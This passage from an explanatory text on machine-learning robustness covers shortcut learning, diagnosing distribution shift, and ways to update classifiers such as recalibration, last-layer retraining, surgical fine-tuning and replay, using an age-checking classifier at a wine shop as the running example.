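Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran a test of this kind in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In a typical image classifier, the earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of the features to score each class. They trained the whole network as usual, then kept the earlier layers' weights fixed and replaced the last layer with a new one, fitted on a small set of pictures in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

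Their evidence that this could work came from Waterbirds. A network whose training pictures all had the usual backgrounds classified only 38.4% of pictures correctly in the worst combination of bird and background. When the team replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, almost as good as a network trained on balanced pictures. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the scenery.

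The team then applied the method to the standard Waterbirds set, in which about 5% of training birds have the wrong background, and to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up 1% of the CelebA photos, so a classifier can use being male as a shortcut for predicting "not blond".

| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
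|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The average weights each group by its share of the training data, and it falls because the shortcut helped on the common groups. Developers who looked only at that average would have rejected both repairs.

These networks had learned from ImageNet before they saw any of the birds or celebrities, so they probably already had useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pairs of small pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. The vehicle was the intended feature and the digit was the shortcut. When digit and vehicle matched in 99% of training pairs, a new last layer recovered the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When they matched in every pair, a new last layer could not recover the vehicle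 with high accuracy. The earlier layers had apparently extracted too little information about the vehicle, which was much harder to learn than the digit.

Other results suggest that the paper's title is too strong. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to judge objects by texture when texture and shape conflict. In the team's own tests, a new last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on pictures with altered textures reached 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to realistic medical data and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst-performing groups but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

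The shop's case is hard because the print pattern predicted the label perfectly and is far simpler than the signs of age. If the developers started from a network that had already learned a lot about faces, a new last layer might be enough. If they trained from fresh weights, the network may contain little information about age. Either way, they need photos in which being a scan doesn't predict being an adult, if only to find out whether a new last layer is enough.

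### Photos on which the rules disagree

A photo can help choose between two rules only if they predict different labels for it. Another 5,000 scanned cards of adults would fit both rules. A scanned card of a ten-year-old is strong evidence against the print-pattern rule, and so is a phone photo of a sixty-year-old labeled "adult".

The developers need to add both phone photos of adults and card scans of minors. If they added only the phone photos of adults, the rule "accept every scan, and judge the face in phone photos" would fit all their data, and the classifier would still approve wine sales to any teenager with a card scan. They might not notice for a long time, since only 20 of the 1,000 customers are minors who use scans.

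Adding a few such photos to the old collection may not change much. With 100 conflicting photos among 10,100, the print-pattern rule is wrong 1% of the time and the face rule 5% of the time, so ordinary training would still favour the print-pattern rule. The face rule has the lower error rate only with more than about 526 conflicting photos. In a separate set of 200 photos, with 50 for each combination of age group and source, the print-pattern rule classifies 100 correctly and the face rule about 190. That is why Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new last layer on balanced data. Developers could also give the conflicting photos more weight in the loss.

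All this assumes that developers have noticed the shortcut, and Shah and colleagues warn that nobody can anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether training on some shortcuts helps models with others. After fine-tuning on a varied set of shortcut cases, models that handle images and text became more accurate on new shortcuts but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Adding ordinary pictures to the fine-tuning data restored much of the lost accuracy but removed part of the gain on new shortcuts.

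Unlabelled photos are cheaper, but a person or a model still has to label them. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies strong models that learn from a weaker model's answers. The benefit shrinks noticeably when the proportion of shortcut-breaking cases differs greatly between the labelled and unlabelled data. This is a reason for the shop not to let the old classifier label the website photos, since it would mark every adult with a phone photo "not adult" and pass its shortcut on.

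If the developers suspect a shortcut but can't identify it, they can train several networks or heads that fit the old labels equally well, run them on the new photos, and look up dates of birth for the photos where the answers differ. Networks that differ only in their random seed may all have learned the same shortcut, so the developers should also check some photos for which all the networks give the same answer.

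## How to tell what has changed

Accuracy at the tills fell from 95% in March to 86% in April. Suppose nobody kept a log of what changed. The cameras may be new, or the current labellers may be applying a different age limit. The staff can tell a changed rule from changed data with a small experiment. They take 400 test photos from March and 400 new ones from April, and label every photo twice, once by the old labelling rule and once by the current one. Then they run the frozen classifier on all 800. Its answers don't depend on the labels, so a single run gives four accuracy figures, one for each month under each rule.

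### Two sets of photos, each labelled twice

These are invented results for three possible histories. The old age limit is 18.

| What happened | Old photos, old rule | Old photos, current rule | New photos, old rule | New photos, current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the data changed | 95% | 95% | 86% | 86% |
| Only the rule changed, to 21 or over | 95% | 83% | 95% | 83% |
| Both changed | 95% | 83% | 86% | 76% |

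If only the data changed, the two rules agree on every photo, and accuracy is lower on the new photos than on the old ones. If only the rule changed, accuracy is the same on both sets of photos, but lower under the new rule than under the old one. The drop comes entirely from customers aged 18 to 20. Suppose each set contains 56 of them, and the classifier accepts 52 and rejects 4. The 52 acceptances are right under the old rule, but only the 4 rejections are right under the new one, so the number of right answers in the whole set falls from 380 to 332, which is 83%.

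When both the data and the objective have changed, the total loss in accuracy may differ from the sum of the two separate losses. In the last row of the table, the classifier accepts only 48 of the 56 on the new photos, so the rule change reduces the number of right answers by 40 instead of 48. Accuracy therefore falls by 19 points in total, rather than 21 (9 + 12).

The score for old photos under the old rule is a control. A frozen classifier must get exactly the score it got in March on the same photos. If it doesn't, someone has changed the weights or the software around them, such as the code that crops and resizes each photo. The developers must also never have trained the classifier on these old photos.

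The staff can tell what has changed only if they can apply both the old and new labelling rules to both the old and new cases. This is easy when the rules depend on dates of birth. If a rule exists only in people's judgement, as with many medical diagnoses, the current labellers have to label a sample of old cases, and ideally the former labellers would label a sample of new ones.

The four figures don't show which change in the data occurred. A broken lamp, a fashion for make-up and a shortcut that has stopped working can all produce the results in the top row. The figures also don't reflect a change in how much each kind of error matters, because they count all mistakes equally.

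### How far to trust 400 labels

If a classifier's true accuracy is a, its score on n randomly chosen photos will be within about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n) of a in 95% of samples. For 400 photos, this margin is 2.1 points at an accuracy of 95% and 3.4 points at 86%. The margin for the difference between two separate samples is √(2.1² + 3.4²), or 4.0 points. The nine-point fall from 95% to 86% is therefore real, and its true size is probably between five and thirteen points.

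With samples of 400 photos, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92% would be within the margin of error. To measure a fall of that size to within one point, the staff would need about 4,700 labelled photos in each set. A sample of 400 is also too small to study particular groups of customers closely. For the 56 people aged 18 to 20, the margin of error on the classifier's accuracy is about seven points.

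Chance matters less when the staff compare two rules on the same photos. If one person with one date of birth gets two different labels, the staff can tell without statistics that the rules differ. Only the size of the effect on accuracy is uncertain.

Unreliable labels are a more awkward problem. Suppose the shop has no dates of birth for the April photos and pays people to judge the faces. If they get a share e of the labels wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, then

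measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If a is 0.95 and e is 0.10, the formula gives 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A classifier that is still right about 95% of customers would score 86% against these labels, so careless labelling alone could explain the April figure. If the labellers and the classifier tend to misjudge the same faces, the measured accuracy will be higher than the formula gives and may exceed the true accuracy.

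The remedy is to have the same people label both sets, with old and new photos mixed together and the dates hidden. Careless labellers will then lower the score on the old photos too. Giving each photo to two people also helps estimate the error rate. Two labellers who each get 10% wrong, independently, will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of photos, so disagreement on 18% suggests that each gets roughly 10% wrong. But two people with the same misconception will make the same mistakes, so high agreement is weaker evidence of good labels than low agreement is of bad ones.

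### What photos without labels can show

The tills supply new photos without extra work, but looking up ages takes time. Statisticians have long had tests for whether two samples come from the same distribution, but these work best with a few numbers per case, and a photo has thousands. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing. They changed some of the test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small images) in known ways, then counted how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level.

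The best method overall used the existing classifier. It runs old and new images through the network and compares the output probabilities one class at a time, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Because testing ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm, the team set the significance level at 0.5% for each. The age classifier has only one probability to compare, so the shop would test whether the distribution of p differs between March and April.

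| New images available | Detected from the classifier's probabilities | Detected from raw pixels | Detected by a classifier trained to tell old from new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 67% |

These averages cover very different changes. With 100 new images, the best method detected a moderate rotation, shift and zoom 67% of the time, but it detected the removal of images from one class only 7% of the time. Such a removal is a label shift, so a shop that minors gradually stop visiting might wait a long time for an alarm. Even with 10,000 images, the method detected faint noise in only 10% of trials. Each figure comes from five random splits of the data, so small differences between methods mean little.

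A test can raise an alarm even when accuracy hasn't fallen. Rabanser and colleagues also used COIL-100, a collection of photos of 100 objects on a turntable, with one half of the turn as old data and the other half as new. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier did no worse on the new views. The tests even found a harmless difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. A shop that ran such a test every day at the 5% level would also get about 18 alarms a year from chance alone.

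To find out whether a shift does harm, the team trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. They then checked the original classifier's answers against labels for the images that the second classifier most confidently called new. This required labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the images, but those images were not typical. If the shop checked only the dimmest photos, it would probably overestimate how much accuracy had fallen across all customers.

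Photos alone cannot reveal concept drift, however many there are. The tills could take exactly the same photos in two versions of April, one in which 70% of the people with a certain made-up look are adults and one in which 40% are. Any procedure that uses only the photos and the frozen classifier would give the same result in both versions, because its inputs would be the same. Measuring the drop in accuracy requires people's actual ages.

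An assumption such as label shift can supply information that the photos lack. If the assumption is false, the shop's calculation still gives an answer, but the answer can be wrong, as it was when dim photos made it seem that 40% of the customers were minors. If make-up came into fashion, more customers would probably also wear it, and a test on the photos could detect that. It would then be sensible to look up the ages of some of the people with that look.

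### Splitting a fall in accuracy into three parts

Once the staff have labels for a sample of new photos, they can estimate how much of the fall in performance comes from different photos and how much from different labels for similar photos. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky give a method for this in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (*Operations Research*, 2025).

An obvious approach would be to change one factor at a time, first the mix of photos and then the labels. The step in between requires the old error rate on the new photos. If some of the new photos are of a kind that never occurred before, no such error rate exists. Cai and colleagues therefore compare labels only on photos that are reasonably common in both populations. They define a shared distribution S in which the frequency of photo x is proportional to

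P(x) × Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

This is zero for any photo that is missing from either the old population P or the new population Q. Now let m_P(x) be the average loss on photos like x in the old population and m_Q(x) the average loss on such photos in the new one. The rise in risk is then

E_Q[m_Q] − E_P[m_P] = (E_S[m_P] − E_P[m_P]) + (E_S[m_Q] − E_S[m_P]) + (E_Q[m_Q] − E_S[m_Q])

The first bracket keeps the old losses and moves from the old mix of photos to the shared one. It is positive if familiar but difficult photos have become more common. The middle bracket keeps the shared mix and replaces the old losses with the new, so it measures the effect of a change in how photos relate to labels. The last bracket moves from the shared mix to the full new one, and it is large if the classifier does badly on photos that were rare or absent before.

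Suppose the shop has added a camera that looks down from the ceiling, and a lamp has failed at the till beside the sweets, so that dim photos now show minors more often. The invented figures are:

| Kind of photo | Share of old photos | Share of new photos | Share in the shared distribution | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 60% | 30% | 50% | 3% | 3% |
| Dim | 40% | 40% | 50% | 8% | 14% |
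| From above | 0% | 30% | 0% | none | 25% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 14% |

For bright photos the formula gives 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.2, and for dim ones 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.2, so each kind makes up half of the shared distribution. The old error rate on that mix is 5.5%, and the new one is 8.5%. The nine-point rise in the error rate therefore splits into 0.5, 3.0 and 5.5 points.

| Source of the rise | Points | Repair it suggests |
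|---|---|---|
| Familiar photos in a new mix | 0.5 | Give the old photos new weights |
| Different labels for similar photos | 3.0 | Add a missing input, or collect new labels |
| Photos that were rare or absent | 5.5 | Collect and label such photos |

With real photos the staff can't count kinds like this, so they train a domain classifier, which estimates the probability π(x) that a photo is new. If the two samples are equally large, each old photo gets a weight proportional to π(x), and each new photo gets a weight proportional to 1 − π(x). In the example, π is 1/3 for bright photos, 1/2 for dim ones and 1 for those from above. The new photos from above get a weight of zero, so the weighted old and new samples are both half bright and half dim. The average losses in the weighted samples estimate E_S[m_P] and E_S[m_Q]. Importance weighting uses a similar classifier, but its weights are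 the odds π/(1 − π), which can be very large, whereas π and 1 − π never exceed 1.

The method needs photos that could have come from either population. If every April photo has the sharpness and colours of a new camera, the domain classifier will identify nearly all of them, leaving almost nothing to compare. The supplement to the journal version recommends checking for this and warns against including any input that identifies the data set. The staff could instead compare a few recorded features, such as brightness and pose. The middle part would then also include any changes in the photos that those features don't capture.

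Some of the fall may also be impossible to repair, perhaps a large part of it, because some photos are hard for any classifier. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing the classifier with models trained separately on each population. In their example, a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job does worse on people aged 18 to 25 than on those younger or older, partly because almost nobody under 18 works, while people aged 18 to 25 may or may not still be studying. The team also trained one model only on people up to 25 and another only on people aged 18 and over. The original model was further behind the up-to-25 model on people aged 18 to 25 than on everyone up to 25. It was further behind the adult model on all adults than on those aged 18 to 25, so it had room to improve on older adults too, even though it was more accurate there.

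### Three census cases with known causes

To test the decomposition, the team created three shifts in 2018 census data and checked whether it recovered the cause. The task was again to predict employment. These are the figures in the preprint, with each part of the fall in percentage points of accuracy:

| Training data | Familiar cases in a new mix | Different labels for similar cases | Rare or absent cases | Repair | Accuracy on the target, before and after |
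|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education; target Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education as an input | 61%, 70% |
| Only people up to 25; target all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66%, 73% |
| Too many people up to 25; target all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training data | 69%, 80% |

In the Maryland case, people with the same age, sex and other recorded inputs were not equally likely to have a job in both states, because people in Maryland have more education on average and education affects employment. Education was missing from the inputs, which made the difference look like concept drift. The team added education to the West Virginia data and retrained on that, without collecting any labels in Maryland for training. In the shop, a record of which till took each photo might similarly explain why dim photos now show more minors.

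The other two cases both involve too few older people in the training data, but they call for different repairs. Giving older people larger weights was enough when they were merely scarce, but there was nothing to reweight when the data had nobody over 25. The sizes of the parts alone would not have shown which repair was needed, since even when reweighting was enough, rare cases accounted for 5.2 points and familiar ones for 2.0. The team relied on knowing how they had made the data and on the familiar part being larger than it was when older people were missing altogether.

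The gains show that each suggested repair can work, but the team didn't try the alternatives on the same problem, so the census cases don't show that the diagnosis led to the best one. The 73% and 80% can't be used to rank the two repairs either, because they come from different training sets. The large gain from reweighting may also be partly due to the model. According to the supplement, it was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, in which each tree could split the data at most twice in a row. Weights matter most when a model is too limited to fit the young and the old equally well, as this one was, so a more flexible model might have gained less.

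### Why aligned features failed on satellite images

A popular way of dealing with changed data is to train a network whose features look the same for old and new images. One such network, the domain adversarial neural network (DANN), trains on labelled old images and unlabelled new ones. It learns features that predict the old labels but don't reveal whether an image is old or new. The hope is that a rule learned on the old images will then work on the new ones.

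Cai and colleagues examined this on a set of satellite images in which the label is how people use the land. The training images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, and the regions of the world appear in different proportions. DANN was no more accurate on the later images than a network with ordinary training. The decomposition, applied to each network's features instead of the raw images, shows where the accuracy went:

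| Part of the fall, in points | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar features in a new mix | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Different labels for similar features | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Rare or absent features | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN made the old and new features much more alike, as intended. But images with similar features now had different labels in the two periods, and this offset almost all of the benefit of the alignment.

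Label shift is one way this can happen. Suppose half the people in the old photos are minors, but only 10 in 100 new customers are. If the features have only two values, "looks like a minor" and "looks like an adult", alignment forces 50 of the 100 new customers into the minors' group. At least 40 of those 50 must be adults. The features now match perfectly, but as a result the classifier turns away at least 40 adults. The satellite figures don't show whether class proportions were the cause there. The DANN results come from one downloaded copy of the network, so the fall might divide differently with another copy.

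DANN would have looked successful in a test on unlabelled images, because the difference between old and new features had almost disappeared. Liu, Wang and colleagues make the related criticism that many benchmarks for such methods implicitly focus on covariate shift, and that conclusions drawn from them can fail when P(y | x) changes.

### Groups in which accuracy falls most

All these methods explain an average, which can hide a serious problem. If overall accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, it may have fallen by two points for everyone or by 20 points for a tenth of the customers. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT that searches for groups with large drops in performance and then for the inputs responsible.

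The user first chooses the smallest group and the smallest fall in performance worth detecting, for example 5% of cases and five points. The method then splits the labelled data in two. It uses the first part to fit models that predict the loss for each kind of case in the old and new populations, then uses these models to find a group where the loss seems to have risen by more than the chosen amount. It uses the second part to test whether that rise is real. The test needs separate data because when a group is picked for its bad results, those results are partly due to chance. The method tests separately for falls caused by a changed mix of inputs and falls caused by changed outcomes, since the two may affect different people.

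If a test confirms that such a group exists, further tests check whether a shift in only a few inputs would explain the fall. Singh and colleagues treat an input as a possible explanation unless the test rules it out. With little data, a test rules out hardly anything, so the remaining inputs are leads for an expert to investigate.

The simulations used 8,000 cases from each population and confined the shift to one group. When the outcome changed, the method detected it in 56% of trials, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests of whether distributions differ. When the mix of inputs changed, the method detected it in 94% of trials, and the general tests did so in 0% and 46%. Since the method missed almost half of the changed outcomes even with thousands of labelled cases, a shop with 400 labelled photos would have to look for much larger effects.

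In one real case, a team trained a network on data from 3,166 people in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance. When they applied it to 12,000 people in Louisiana, accuracy fell by 13.7% on average. In a group that made up 50.6% of the Louisiana data, changed outcomes alone lowered accuracy by 19.4%, and tests suggested that demographic inputs were involved. The team then compared retraining the model for everyone, on all inputs, with an update limited to that group and those inputs. They measured the results by AUC, the probability (here in percent) that a model ranks a randomly chosen insured person above a randomly chosen uninsured one.

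| Model | Everyone | Group where the original model did badly | Group where full retraining did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | not given |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Updated for the affected group only | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The limited update did best in every column, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks in the table. In the column for everyone, the 95% intervals overlap (71.0 to 75.0 for full retraining and 72.8 to 76.8 for the limited update), and in the last column they are very wide. The team also chose the group in the last column because full retraining had done badly on it, and the comparison includes no group chosen because the limited update had done badly on it. The results do show that retraining for everyone can leave some people with a poor model while the average improves.

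The other case had a simpler cause. The team took a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital, trained on 7,468 cases from an academic hospital, and applied it to 6,515 cases from a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, and by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new cases. The tests for a changed mix of inputs and for changed outcomes both pointed to the number of visits to the emergency department. Singh and colleagues took this as a hint that the input had a different meaning in the two hospitals. The hospitals had in fact extracted the number from their records in different ways. After the team corrected the extraction, the method no longer found a significant fall due to the mix of inputs.

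Neither the patients nor the labelling rule had caused that part of the fall, and fixing it required no training. The same could happen at the tills if the new cameras stored red and blue in the opposite order. Every face would reach the classifier with a bluish tint, and accuracy on new photos would drop under both labelling rules. The staff could fix it by swapping the two colours back.

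## Fine-tuning, training from scratch, or a smaller correction

Swapping two colours back fixes the classifier without changing its weights. When the problem is in the model, developers can change anything from one number to every weight. The table orders the possible updates by how much they change. Its label counts are rough orders of magnitude for a two-class image classifier.

| Update | What changes | What it assumes | New labels |
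|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | One or two numbers applied to the output | The model still ranks cases in the right order | A few hundred |
| New final layer | The weights that combine the features | The earlier layers extract the right features | Hundreds |
| Fine-tuning some layers | One part of the network | The rest of the network still suits the new data | Hundreds to a few thousand |
| Fine-tuning all layers | Every weight, starting from its current value | The old weights are a good starting point | Thousands |
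| Training from scratch | Every weight, starting from fresh values | There are enough valid labels, old and new together | Tens of thousands in total, including old ones that are still right |

A larger update can repair more kinds of failure, but it also estimates more parameters from the same labels, so chance affects the result more.

### Recalibrating the output

Recalibration leaves the network alone and applies a formula to its probabilities. It uses the log-odds of a probability p, which are ln(p / (1 − p)):

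new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The intercept a moves all the probabilities up or down, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them together. The wine shop correction multiplied the odds by nine, which is an intercept of ln 9, or about 2.2. That intercept came from the class proportions, whereas recalibration estimates it from labelled cases. A slope below 1 corrects a network that is too confident. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.60 becomes 0.55.

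Recalibration with a positive b keeps the photos in the same order. It therefore can't help the network that learned the print pattern on identity cards, because that network ranks a 15-year-old's card scan above an adult's phone photo.

Few labels are enough because the correction has few parameters to estimate. For the intercept alone, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over the labelled photos. With 400 photos and an average p(1 − p) of 0.1, the margin is 0.31, so the corrected odds are within a factor of about 1.4 of the right ones.

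Doctors have used this approach for years with logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a coefficient, adds the results to an intercept and turns the total into a probability. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* updated one such model of complications after lung surgery in three ways. These are some of its numbers:

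| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | All coefficients refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Age | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| Open-chest surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| AUC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

The new intercept roughly halves every patient's predicted odds of a complication. The slope multiplies every coefficient by about 1.34. Refitting changes each coefficient separately, and open-chest surgery now lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it. All three updates brought the probabilities acceptably close to the observed frequencies. Refitting improved the ranking by 0.009, which is small next to a 95% interval of 0.644 to 0.762, so it isn't clear that the new coefficients are better.

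The choice of update should depend on what has gone wrong. *Learning from drops*, an article on cancer tests, suggests recalibration when the model still ranks patients well, and re-estimating its coefficients when the relation between inputs and outcome differs substantially. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* concerns a heart complication of Kawasaki disease that affected 2.4% of patients in one group and 9.7% in the other, so a new intercept was the natural choice.

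### A test before refitting

Developers can also use statistical tests to choose an update. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a procedure by Davis and colleagues for doing this with clinical models. Such procedures fit several updates of increasing size to recent cases and select the smallest one that does not predict significantly worse than the larger ones, so a hospital keeps its old coefficients if recalibration passes.

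Davis and colleagues applied the procedure to a model that predicts acute kidney injury after a heart catheter examination, and followed it for six years. The monitored model needed one retraining and two recalibrations, and its probabilities stayed well calibrated. Without updates, the original model came to overestimate the risk. The comparison also included a model retrained every year, but the monitored model did well without a fixed schedule.

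Later evidence on such tests is mixed. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that updating helped whichever method was used, but that a closed testing procedure (one that tests the candidate updates in a fixed order) never did better than recalibrating every time. Closed testing and constant refitting often needed substantially more data to match recalibration. A significance test can also show that refitting helps without showing that it helps enough to matter. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, which concerns early pregnancy, the test favoured refitting in both data sets, but refitting improved the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) only from 0.158 to 0.157 in one set and from 0.267 to 0.266 in the other.

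Updating a model can also add noise when nothing has changed. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, models updated while the event rate was constant ended up slightly worse calibrated than the model that was never updated.

Refitting one of these models takes little work because it has perhaps a dozen coefficients. A face network has millions of weights, so it is more worthwhile to test whether a small correction is enough.

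### How fine-tuning can distort good features

If recalibration fails because the classifier ranks examples in the wrong order, the next step depends on whether the network's features are still useful. A new final layer works only if they are, in which case it can undo reliance on a shortcut. Fine-tuning can improve the features, but it can also damage them.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain the damage with a very small network, and a version of it fits the shop. Suppose a network scores how old people look from two measurements, x₁ for wrinkles and x₂ for grey hair:

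score = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

The part in brackets is the feature, and v is the final layer. The correct score is x₁ + x₂. Earlier training has already produced a perfect feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the developers only need v = 1. They attach a new final layer with v = 0 and fine-tune the whole model on photos from a ski resort, where hats hide everyone's hair, so x₂ is always zero.

Each training step changes b₂ in proportion to x₂, so b₂ stays at 1. The steps raise v and b₁ together until v × b₁ = 1, which makes every score at the resort correct. With a squared loss and very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at its initial value of −1, so training ends with b₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79. When the customers take off their hats, grey hair counts for 0.79 instead of 1. Stopping early would not help, because v rises from 0 throughout training and is closest to 1 at the end.

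If the developers train only the final layer, they get v = 1 and leave the feature unchanged, so the scores are right with and without hats. If they then fine-tune the whole network, the weights don't change because the error is already zero. With real data some error remains, but the features still change much less than if the developers had fine-tuned the whole network from the start.

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten image problems, testing each model on images like those used for fine-tuning and on images from a different population. On average, models with every layer fine-tuned classified 85% of the familiar images and 59% of the others correctly. Models with only the final layer trained classified 83% and 66% correctly. Training the final layer first and then the whole network takes little extra computation, and it beat ordinary fine-tuning by about one percentage point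 on familiar images and ten on the others.

The advantage depends on good initial features and a large difference between the two populations. When the features were poorer, or the populations nearly the same, ordinary fine-tuning could match or beat a new final layer on the unfamiliar images too. The experiments started with a final layer that had not been trained for the task. A shop that adapts its classifier to new cameras already has a final layer trained for the same labels, so fine-tuning should do less of this kind of damage. The risk is greater if the shop changes the age limit and attaches a new final layer.

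### Which layers to tune

Developers can also limit the damage by freezing most of the network. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned one block of layers at a time on a small set of labelled images from the new population. The best block depended on what had changed:

| Change | Example in the experiments | Best part to tune | Possible case in the shop |
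|---|---|---|---|
| In the raw image | Noise or blur | First layers | New cameras |
| In the kinds of thing within a class | Different vegetables under "vegetables" | Middle layers | Customers from an age group that was rare before |
| In how features relate to labels | Every label swapped for another | Final layer | A new age limit |

The pattern makes sense because the early layers turn pixels into simple local patterns and the final layer turns features into answers. A noisy camera changes the pixels but not how a feature, such as a wrinkle, relates to the answer. On artificially corrupted images, tuning only the first block gave accuracy almost three percentage points higher than tuning the whole network.

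The experiments also included two natural changes: medical images from a different hospital, and satellite images from other places and times. Lighting differs between hospitals, so the medical case is mainly a change in the raw image. In the satellite images, the shape and spacing of buildings matter more.

| Layers tuned | Medical images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
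| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Final layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Tuning the wrong layers can be worse than tuning all of them. Each figure averages only three runs, and some varied by several points between runs, so small differences are weak evidence. Automatic rules for choosing layers could beat full fine-tuning but did no better than a well-informed choice by hand.

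On corrupted images, tuning the first block helped even with one labelled image per class. Its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as labels increased, because plenty of data prevents a large update from fitting chance patterns. The shop therefore has good reason to freeze most layers if it has 500 labelled photos from the new cameras, but much less reason if it has 50,000.

Limiting the update matters even more without labels. Lee and colleagues adapted networks to corrupted ImageNet photos by training them to be more confident in their own answers, carrying each change over to the next photo. Accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8% when the procedure could change every weight, but rose to 49.0% when it could change only the first block.

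### Forgetting, and keeping the old data

Suppose the shop fine-tunes its classifier only on photos taken under the broken lamp. Errors on bright photos no longer add to the loss, so training can make them more common. Once the lamp works again, the classifier may do worse than it did before the lamp failed. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If the old labels are still right, the simplest remedy is replay, mixing old labelled photos with the new ones.

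The work on CLIP, the family of models that match pictures to text, shows how much replay matters. Garg and colleagues divided billions of captioned pictures by year and compared ways to produce an up-to-date model each year from 2016 to 2022. Retraining meant starting from fresh weights on all the data collected so far. The other methods continued from last year's weights. These are results for their second-largest collection:

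| Method | Total computation | ImageNet | Retrieval, earlier years | Retrieval, current year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch every year | 4.1 | 53.6% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Continue on old and new data, with extra computation | 1.5 | 53.0% | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| Continue on old and new data | 1 | 48.9% | 62.1% | 57.3% |
| Continue on new data only | 1 | 44.7% | 52.6% | 58.4% |

On the current year's pictures, a model trained further on only new data did nearly as well as one retrained from scratch, but it did much worse on pictures from earlier years. Replaying old data during training recovered most of that loss. With some extra computation, the continued model came close to the retrained one on pictures from every year, while still using less than half as much computation in total.

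Replay can work with only part of the old data. When the team limited the old data to the amount that arrives in one year, split equally among all past years, retrieval for earlier years was still 60.9%. A developer who has to delete all the old data can average the old and new weights, which raised retrieval for earlier years slightly, from 52.6% to 55.2%.

Most of the saving in computation comes from how the comparison is designed. Each continued update gets one unit of computation. Retraining gets one unit for the first year's model, two for the second, and so on up to seven for the seventh, which adds up to 28 units against 7 for continuing. For the smaller collections, with four time steps, the totals are 10 and 4, a ratio of 2.5. Continuing saves computation for a company that needs a current model every year, but one that needs a model only in the seventh year could train once from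 scratch for 7 units, the same as the whole series of updates.

When each update used the same amount of computation, continuing to train the existing model worked far better than restarting. On one of the smaller collections, the continued model reached 29.3% on ImageNet and the restarted one reached 5.2%, because a single unit of computation was not enough to train a good model from scratch.

### Evidence for starting afresh

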